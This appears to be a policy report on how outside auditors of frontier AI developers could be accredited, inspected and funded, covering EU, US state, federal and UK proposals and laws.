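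| How they lose their status | Suspension or withdrawal by the authority | They have no formal status to lose | The Commission ends the appointment |
| Required test on known faults | None | None | None |

The best argument for the flexible track is that a formal one would have left developers with almost nobody to hire. Most member states were late in naming authorities even for the high-risk rules, which build on decades of product law, and frontier evaluation has no comparable base. A detailed standard might also tie evaluators to methods that new models soon make obsolete, and its paperwork could exclude a small group of specialists who know more about pathogens than any large testing company. Accreditation also doesn't, by itself, measure how many faults an evaluator misses.

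However, the developer decides whether an evaluator is competent to assess its model, and usually pays that evaluator too. The Code also has no equivalent of the rule requiring notified bodies to tell one another about refusals, so an evaluator may never learn that a previous one withdrew because the developer offered too little time or access.

Tlaie and Farrell accept that the field is immature but argue for strict requirements from the start, because early habits become hard to change. The requirements would apply first to the most capable models and then spread to others. They want national authorities, such as safety institutes, to certify or accredit evaluators. interface adds that developers would be more willing to share information with assessors they trust, and sees accreditation as a way to build that trust.

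The shortage of evaluators is a good reason to postpone compulsory accreditation, but not to skip testing their results. The three virologists could take a proficiency test without a quality manual, as long as they had a model with a known dangerous ability and enough access to look for it.

The Code comes close to this idea but doesn't adopt it. It lists model organisms, which are models with planted faults, among the methods for evaluating a developer's model, but doesn't suggest using them to test the evaluator. It also calls for developers to leave a safety margin for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". To apply that properly, a developer would need to know how often evaluators had been wrong, but the Code doesn't require anyone to collect those figures. An independent reproduction of an evaluation counts as evidence of rigour under the Code, but a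 developer can offer other evidence instead.

The AI Office could repeat an outside evaluator's work under Article 92, with better access than the evaluator had. If it found a danger the evaluator had missed, it would have direct evidence of how well the evaluator had done its work, after allowing for the difference in access. But it may use Article 92 only to check a developer's compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, so it apparently couldn't open an evaluation just to test an evaluator.

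## How would proposed frontier AI auditors be accredited and inspected?

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a frontier developer decides whether an outside evaluator is good enough. Several groups have proposed giving that decision to someone else. In the most detailed plan, by Brundage and colleagues, private auditors would examine frontier developers, an accreditation programme would admit the auditors, and a separate body would inspect the auditors' work.

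Some of the plan's supporters have a stake in it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that launched in January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that aims to make frontier audits effective and universal. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already evaluate models and would presumably get more work if audits became normal.

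### Four levels of assurance

An audit that tests only a company's public chatbot can miss risks elsewhere in the company, such as an internal research model with wider permissions or a version with weaker safeguards given to one customer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want each report to state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how far the auditor relied on the company's word.

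| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Who audits | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–600,000 |
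| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least; partial view of the internals, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations, possibly with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; full access to models, records and staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several accredited auditors, with money from a source other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
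| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and say the leading companies should reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research, for example on how to prove that a company has not secretly trained a large model. They might be ready in 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

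An AAL-2 audit is more likely than an AAL-1 audit to find results that a developer left out. Suppose a developer ran 40 tests of whether its model would help with cyberattacks and reported only the 30 with favorable results. An AAL-1 auditor would largely take the report at face value. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the tests and read internal records, and so would have a fair chance of discovering the ten missing tests.

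An assurance level describes how much the auditors could examine and how they went about it, but Brundage and colleagues don't attach a figure for missed faults to any level. Two teams with AAL-2 access could differ greatly in skill and still issue reports with the same label. Anyone who measured auditors' skill could still use the levels as a standard way to report the access behind each score.

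### Accrediting people and organisations

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended). An organisation could earn accreditation through its credentialed staff and its quality management system. People without credentials could still do limited technical work, which would let the field draw on graduate students and professors.

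Like the EU's requirements for notified bodies, these criteria mostly concern qualifications and procedures. The recommendation does not include a test in which applicants must find a known fault.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose proficiency tests for individual evaluators, with blind testing where feasible. They use the American term "independent verification organisation" for a licensed body that checks AI systems against set criteria, and they want such bodies to examine everyday business uses as well as frontier models.

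An organisation's licence would depend on its staff holding current credentials. The licence would cover only stated kinds of work, so a body approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be approved to assess a model's hacking ability.

This is the clearest call for blind proficiency testing in these proposals, but it concerns individuals, and an audit depends on a team and its working conditions. Three evaluators who each pass might still miss a fault if their employer gives them four days for a job that needs twenty. Disguising a test would also be difficult because frontier evaluators know the few possible clients. Kalkar and colleagues add that an evaluator can apply a method perfectly and still miss a fault that the method cannot detect. They want research institutes to validate the methods separately, and evaluators to admit when no reliable method exists.

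No accreditation programme for auditors of frontier developers appears to have started, but narrower schemes are under way. The audit firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation to audit against AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, and expects full accreditation after a witnessed assessment. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* describes a free Singaporean programme for technical testers, planned for the third quarter of 2026, with renewal every 12 months. Kalkar and colleagues were therefore slightly too sweeping when they wrote in November 2026 that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators existed.

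Neither scheme is designed for auditing a whole frontier company. Brundage and colleagues reserve AAL-2 audits for accredited organisations, so nobody can yet perform one exactly as they define it, although some evaluators probably have the skill.

Evaluators' access to AI companies is advancing faster than their accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed independent evaluators with privileges similar to those of employees. In terms of access alone, this should go well beyond AAL-1. The researchers also report tensions over what these evaluators may publish, and worry that working inside a company will lead them to adopt its view of which questions matter.

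### What the American accounting board does

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect the auditors. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere. Accounting firms must register with it before they can audit companies listed in the United States.

The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Its inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random. They read parts of each audit file, question the audit team and decide whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion.

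Inspectors found at least one failure to gather enough evidence in 46% of the financial audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The 2024 figure for the four largest firms was 20%. These rates probably overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors choose difficult ones to review. They also don't measure how many false accounts the auditors missed, since an auditor can reach the right conclusion with too little evidence.

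The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, bar people from working for registered firms, and revoke a firm's registration, which ends its right to audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, approves the board's rules and budget and can overturn its penalties. The law requires listed companies and brokers to fund the board.

Opponents have challenged the PCAOB in court and in Congress. The Supreme Court allowed the board to continue in 2010 but made it easier for the SEC to dismiss board members, and in 2021 the SEC dismissed the board's chair. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its duties to the SEC, but the provision was dropped in the Senate. An AI board could be equally exposed to political pressure. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its members, so that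 no single government controls it.

Of the seven checks on evaluators, the PCAOB relies mainly on reviewing finished files. It does not test accounting firms by sending them books with a planted fraud. File review loses much of its value if auditors know in advance which files will be inspected. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained leaked lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and staff revised some of the files. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in training exams.

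A board overseeing frontier AI auditors could inspect every audit, because there are so few frontier developers. Auditors would then gain nothing from a leaked list of planned inspections.

### Repeating an AI audit

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI board could go beyond file review by having a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. They say the board's designers should study this method but do not work out how it would operate. The design is still at the research stage. MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*, a page from a research mentoring programme, lists building such a board among its sample projects.

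Developers already ask outsiders to repeat some of their own tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes the benefits and difficulties. Repeating a test can expose programming errors, biased scoring and results that depend on the exact wording of a question. But the second tester needs a nearly identical version of the model, the original prompts and the scoring rules, and developers may be unable to share some of these without revealing trade secrets.

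Models also answer differently each time. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in every 500 attempts, and two equally careful auditors each make 1,000 attempts. Each has an 86% chance of seeing the instructions at least once, and there is about a 23% chance that only one auditor will see them. A board that treated every disagreement as poor work would punish many auditors for bad luck. To avoid this, it would have to repeat more than one audit or make far more attempts the second time.

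Cost is another obstacle, since repeating an AAL-2 audit in full could cost another million dollars. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for repeated work from a protected reserve. Neither the companies funding the reserve nor the original evaluators could veto the work. The proposed oversight body would review the quality of some evaluations chosen at random, along with high-stakes evaluations and those that had drawn credible complaints. Evaluators would have to reanalyse unsupported conclusions at their own expense. After serious or repeated failures, they would get no new assignments while the body reconsidered their licence.

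Any official board will take time to set up, so Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports on audit quality, at least quarterly. One proposed measure is whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

This comparison would reveal erratic judgement, but agreement does not show that the auditors are right. In the earlier example of 100 models, two auditors who caught the same 20% of faults would agree about every model, and both would miss 24 faults. Because the auditors are given the same evidence, the comparison also tests only how they interpret it, not whether they would have found it.

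### Rules from evaluators and developers

Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. METR, RAND, Transluce, AVERI and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these conditions. Evaluators need at least to be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work. Brundage and colleagues add that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and rules out payment that depends on the results.

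An evaluator could cite AEF-1 to ask for more access when a developer offers only four days and a few hundred queries, and readers could see from the report where an evaluation fell short of the standard. But AEF-1 sets conditions for individual evaluations, and a weak evaluator could presumably meet all of them.

Adan and colleagues also point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data or model access were at most partly independent. An evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still depend on that developer for free computing credits.

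The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessors a more modest role. They can check a developer's tests, try different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. In the Forum's view, their work complements internal safety processes rather than replacing them. Developers decide when and how deeply to involve them. The Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do this work well and that the field lacks technical standards, but leaves accreditation to a later publication.

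The Forum argues that a developer's own staff know its systems best, which is probably true. Brundage and colleagues ask whether outsiders can believe what those staff report. A developer's team might find more faults than any auditor and still face pressure to approve a launch on time, so the quality of internal testing doesn't by itself determine whether outside audits are needed.

### Private or public auditors

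*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine audit regimes, most of them American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and finance. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market.

They therefore want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially tests that require access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could audit governance and security, and run tests that only require querying a model. A public body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees.

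The study describes who audits in each industry but doesn't measure which auditors perform best. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the industry's conditions, and they measure those conditions with rough proxies. For public concern, for example, they use the number of Google News results. Their comparison gives a reason to expect more public involvement in high-risk AI, but a pattern across nine cases can't establish that public auditors miss fewer faults.

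Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors. They argue that most governments have trouble hiring enough specialists and keeping pace with new models. They also argue that spreading audits across private organisations prevents any one institution from gaining too much power over AI oversight. Governments would set minimum requirements, supervise the auditors and punish negligent work.

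Their own staffing figures weaken the argument about hiring. They report more than 100 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, compared with roughly 21 to 50 employees at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. But the US government's institute had far fewer resources than the British one. Governments can evidently recruit these specialists if they spend enough, though a change in budget or policy could reverse that.

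Stein and colleagues also expect private auditors to be lenient when the companies they audit choose them. Having a public body appoint the auditors would reduce that risk, but the tendering process can be slow and inflexible.

In practice, the two groups disagree less than one would expect from their labels. Brundage and colleagues expect governments to be involved at AAL-4, and Stein and colleagues would leave much of the work at AAL-1 to private firms. They disagree mainly about the audits in between, which require someone to inspect a model's internals and the company's confidential records.

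### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

Kalkar and colleagues say that in November 2026 frontier developers still chose and paid for most of their own evaluations. They compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities could take them to another rating agency. The Gujarat auditors also depended on the plants they inspected.

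In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed that an international consortium assign evaluators to developers. The consortium would accredit each evaluator for particular types of risk and might set fixed prices so that evaluators could not win work with cheaper, shallower tests. Several evaluators would examine each frontier system. The consortium might also conceal their identities from the developer to protect them from retaliation for unwelcome findings.

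Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could probably guess who had tested its model because the field is so small, and that fixed prices might breach antitrust law. They also leave open how to fund the consortium. Developer fees would be the obvious source, while government subsidies could expose the consortium to political pressure.

Kalkar and colleagues work out the funding in more detail. Developers would pay compulsory, sliding-scale fees into a common fund. An administrator independent of both developers and evaluators would then choose, assign and pay the evaluator. The scheme draws partly on the PCAOB, which collects compulsory fees, and partly on the US drug regulator, which charges companies for reviewing their medicines.

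Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* makes a similar case for a pooled fund, but would have the companies create it themselves, with initial funding coming through the Frontier Model Forum. This fund could start sooner because it needs no new law, but companies could stop contributing after a damaging report. Kalkar and colleagues see the same risk in the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions about online content. Meta placed $130 million in an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to add more money.

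Insurers are another possible source of funds. Brundage and colleagues argue that an insurer wants an accurate audit because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. This incentive should work best for ordinary losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files. An insurer has less reason to pay for a thorough search for catastrophic risks if its policy excludes them or caps the payout far below the damage. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI.

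Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they call for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Their own plan also depends on changing who pays, since AAL-3 requires money from a source other than the audited company.

### Early rules in a small field

Accreditation could make weak methods permanent, and developers would learn to pass any tests it required. Brundage and colleagues warn that conventional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. They want lasting rules about what an audit should achieve and methods that can change with the technology.

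Kalkar and colleagues would introduce requirements in stages. An oversight body would at first check only expertise and documented quality management, then require validated methods once these existed. This is practical for an immature field, but early accreditation would provide little evidence about the quality of audit results.

Proficiency testing could fill part of this gap without prescribing a method, because an organiser can plant a fault and score evaluators on whether they find it. The organiser would have to keep changing the faults, or evaluators would prepare for the old ones.

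Another risk is that, with so few evaluators, a few organisations or their clients will control the field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier safety evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that many of these people share social circles and views about the risks with developers' employees. Even if they were all honest, they could overlook the same faults.

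Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest limiting the number of certificates for each type of risk, so that evaluators compete to hold one. But the limit could protect established evaluators from newcomers with better methods, especially if the established evaluators help write the criteria.

Ordinary independence rules are hard to apply in such a small market. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their annual fees. To keep every client at or below 10%, an auditor needs at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit, although auditors could also find clients that are not frontier developers.

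The proposed rules would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, and impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors. If a long wait excluded too many experts, recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. Many members of the oversight board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to limit the risk of capture.

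Large professional firms could add staff quickly, and Anthropic has already partnered with the consulting company Accenture to create an evaluation practice. Such firms can draw income from many clients. They may also want to sell other services to the developers they audit, but Brundage and colleagues would keep those services strictly separate from auditing.

Small auditors could also be sued by a developer whose share price falls after a critical report, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit might ruin an organisation with 20 employees. Auditors may therefore avoid the riskiest systems, where an outside check would be most valuable. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice, with limits so that the developer and the auditor cannot both escape liability for the same harm.

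## Has any law or government programme created licensed AI auditors?

California has passed two laws under which the state will approve AI auditors, but has not approved any yet. One lets a state agency designate auditors it considers expert. The other will bar unregistered auditors from certain work from 2029. Illinois will make the largest developers commission a yearly audit from 2028, but lets them choose the auditor. Two members of Congress have proposed federal licences, and the UK government has decided to start by certifying individuals.

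### Compulsory audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

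Section 10(d) requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models. It doesn't require a licence or accreditation, so in practice the developer decides who is competent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", and the section expressly allows fees, so an auditor that earns most of its income from one developer may still qualify.

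The audit covers the developer's compliance with Section 10, which mostly means publishing a safety framework and following it. Suppose that under a framework, a model is safe to release if it answers fewer than 20% of a set of questions about pathogens. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the test and that the model scored 14%. The developer has followed its framework even if the questions were badly chosen. The section also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a thorough auditor might therefore investigate whether the model really is safe. But a false statement doesn't break the rule if it was made reasonably and in good faith.

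The auditor gets better access than most frontier evaluators had at the end of 2025. It receives all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect trade secrets, but they also leave fewer records for anyone who later checks the auditor's work.

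The report must describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days and sends the same version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Readers will learn how the auditor worked, which developers' own documents have often left out. But they won't see the evidence, because the Act exempts audit work papers from freedom-of-information requests if the state obtains them.

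The civil penalties that Levi and colleagues describe apply to developers, who can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to commission the audit, and up to $3 million for later ones. Section 10(d) provides no check on the auditor once the developer has hired it. Auditors are not licensed, so one that misses a violation may lose its reputation but cannot have a licence revoked.

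### California and New York chose disclosure first

California's main law on frontier models is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law dropped this requirement, but large developers must still describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. If no outside evaluators were involved, a developer can comply by disclosing that.

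New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, also relies on developers' disclosures, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither state's law has an equivalent to Illinois's audit duty. Neither law therefore had to define a qualified auditor.

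California legislators removed audit requirements from SB 53, a law on companion chatbots and a bill on AI in health care. The California Assembly committee found a possible explanation in a letter from the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups. The letter said that auditors needed professional standards, certification and consequences for misconduct as well as independence, and that hardly any such profession existed for AI. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and how to hold them to account.

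That is a generous reading of the letter, which opposed a bill to register auditors. Its signatories might have found another objection even if the framework had been in place. But they were right that requiring audits achieves little if nobody can tell a good auditor from a bad one.

### SB 813 and the designated auditor

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both of California's auditor laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 provides for "independent verification organizations", Kalkar and colleagues' term for licensed evaluators. It is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill.

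The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write application rules, designation criteria and suspension procedures. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. A verifier may accept payment from the developer at market rates if the amount doesn't depend on the findings.

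The listed criteria do not include a test on a known fault. But the law defines a verification organisation as one with "demonstrated expertise", and the agency could require applicants to demonstrate it by finding a fault that the examiner has planted. It could instead accept a list of diplomas and past clients.

The organisation must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report contains summaries of its standards and methods, changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence, and changes to the information in its application. This counts as document review on the list of seven checks. The report does not have to mention any dangerous models the organisation cleared in the past year.

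The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
- lapses in cybersecurity.

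Missing several faults might count as conduct that calls an organisation's competence into question, but the agency only has to write procedures for dealing with such conduct. The law doesn't require the agency to visit the organisation, sample its files or repeat its tests.

An earlier version of the bill would have set up a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a stricter one for safety. The commission could also have run voluntary pilot programmes to test whether its standards worked. These pilots could have produced some evidence about which audit methods find faults, although the commission would not have been obliged to run any. Legislators removed all of these provisions before the bill became law.

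### AB 1405 and the registered auditor

The second law, AB 1405, is closer to an ordinary licence. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

This definition seems to leave out much of frontier evaluators' work. A firm that checks whether a developer has the controls SB 53 requires would have to register, but a firm hired to test whether a developer's model can help someone hack a power station probably would not, unless the test is part of a compliance audit. The Illinois audits presumably fall outside the definition too, because they concern another state's law.

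To register, an auditor lists its certifications and the laws it audits against, describes its services in up to 500 words and submits its standard operating procedure. The agency doesn't have to examine the auditor's competence first. The auditor doesn't have to produce performance figures, but if it makes claims about how accurate, reliable or valid its methods are, it must describe the basis for them. For example, an auditor that advertises a 95% detection rate would have to explain where the figure came from, and buyers could read the explanation online, apart from any trade secrets.

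Registered auditors must also follow rules of conduct. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had a material role in what is being audited. The team must together have the necessary skills. Each report must disclose what the auditor could not examine and any material gaps in access. This is useful because an AI audit may find no problems only because the auditor had too few queries.

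Accountants can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards. Those rules also require specialised expertise, which accountancy's standards replace with a general duty of competence. Complaints about accountants go to the state's Board of Accountancy, whose investigators may know little about testing AI models.

Under AB 1405, other auditors are checked when someone complains. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency "may investigate" and obtain the information it needs. Auditors must keep the documentation behind their results for ten years, so an investigator could review the finished file. An auditor can be removed from the registry for a violation, but first gets a chance to correct or contest it. Employers may not retaliate against staff who report violations, and staff are more likely than the public to know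 that an audit skipped tests. If an honest auditor misses a fault, nobody has reason to complain until the fault causes harm.

The registry could be expensive for a small profession. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost the state $5–10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year, a heavy charge for a non-profit with 20 employees. The enacted version may cost less, and fees can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

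California's designation criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and the registry may open a year later, so the first compulsory audits may begin before California has designated any auditors. Developers in Illinois could later choose an auditor with a Californian designation as evidence of competence, though neither state requires that.

### Virginia and other states

As introduced, Virginia's SB 384 would have let organisations apply for a licence to assess AI systems against standards for preventing injury and property damage, according to Legilist's *SB 384* (2026). The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) only ordered a legislative commission to study the idea and report by 1 November 2026.

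The study had to examine whether measurable indicators of risk exist and how people now evaluate measures to reduce that risk. If the commission recommended a framework, it also had to consider whether licensing was feasible and which state agency could run it. The act doesn't create any licensed organisations, so it has no provision for monitoring them.

TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 813, cited a proposal for verification organisations in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut as signs of a growing patchwork of state rules. According to the California Assembly committee, TechNet warned that companies could face incompatible "best practices" in different states without becoming any safer. SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and, where practicable, to accept reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

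### A federal licence, and federal limits on the states

The most detailed licensing plan in the United States is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. Large frontier developers would have to hire private verifiers licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. These verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework reduces catastrophic risks to an acceptable level (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which is harder than judging whether the developer follows its framework.

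Under the licensing scheme summarised by the California Assembly committee, the Center would set qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice for verifiers. Developers would engage a verifier twice a year and give it timely access to unredacted materials, staff and records. The Center would review the results, publish aggregate findings and refer problems to the attorney general. It could suspend or revoke the licence of a verifier that failed to comply with the Act.

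Reviewing every audit's results could count as the fourth check on the list, a review of finished files, if the Center also read the evidence behind them. There are only a few frontier developers, so the Center could read all the evidence. Because it already tests models, it might even repeat some of the work. The committee's summary includes no duty to do so and no test with known faults.

The draft would also protect verifiers from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Small auditors may need some protection. But if injured people can't sue a careless verifier, deterrence depends more on the threat of losing the licence, which won't prevent much carelessness unless the Center can detect it.

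The bipartisan draft bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This could displace the Illinois audit duty. California's two laws might be safer because they regulate auditors, not developers, though a court could disagree. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding state law a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

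Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced part of the draft as a bill that would require audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Illinois has already prepared for such a federal law. Its agency may let developers comply with federal rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

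The White House has tried to restrain the states without an act of Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 treats excessive regulation of AI as a threat to competitiveness, according to Linford & Co's *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026* (2026). An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state law. Illinois passed its audit requirement despite strong opposition from the administration. Around the start of June 2026, President Trump signed another order, which IAPP describes as a turn towards oversight of the most powerful models, at least for national security.

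### Britain starts with people

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compared three approaches it could support in its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025): certifying the people who evaluate AI, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with people because the standards needed to judge processes and firms were still immature and the techniques were changing quickly. As a first step, it planned a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills evaluators need.

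Certifying individuals makes sense for a young field, and it would suit freelancers and academics who have no quality manual to show an accreditation body. The exam would determine whether certification reveals anything about their results. It could require candidates to find a hidden fault in a model, or it could consist of multiple-choice questions about ethics. Like the tests that Kalkar and colleagues propose for individuals, certification leaves out working conditions such as time and access. The plan is voluntary and doesn't stop uncertified people from selling evaluations.

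On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, an international agreement that would cover independent checks on AI among other subjects (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Britain wants to pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency, so governments presumably still have to negotiate who would perform the checks and who would approve the checkers.

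| Law or plan | Who judges the auditor | Provision for checks afterwards | Nearest check on the list | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit duty | The developer | None in the audit section | None | Enacted; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | State agency | Yearly report on methods, funding and governance | Document review | Enacted; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, since registration needs only information | Agency may investigate complaints | Review of finished files, if it investigates | Enacted; compulsory from 2029 |
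| Virginia SB 384 | Not decided | None | None | Study ordered; report was due by 1 November 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Federal Center | Center reviews audit results and can revoke licences | Review of finished files, if it reads the evidence | Draft; audit part introduced as a bill |
| UK roadmap | A future certification scheme for individuals | Not decided | Not decided | Voluntary; published in 2025 |

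### Would a licence make audits better?

Supporters of licensing want to settle who is qualified to audit AI, which Illinois has left open. The Alliance for Secure AI, which backed both California bills, told legislators that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. A licence would let a developer, a court or an insurer rely on someone else's judgement of the auditor, and the auditor could lose it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that California's laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected, and that audits work best against defined expectations.

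Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813. In ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, he argues that independent experts can keep up with the technology, whereas a law that prescribes a single test cannot. Trahan's office likewise expects private verifiers to adapt faster than a federal regulator. This is a good reason to leave methods out of a statute. But letting verifiers change their methods makes later checks more important, because an organisation approved for its methods in 2028 may be using quite different ones by 2030.

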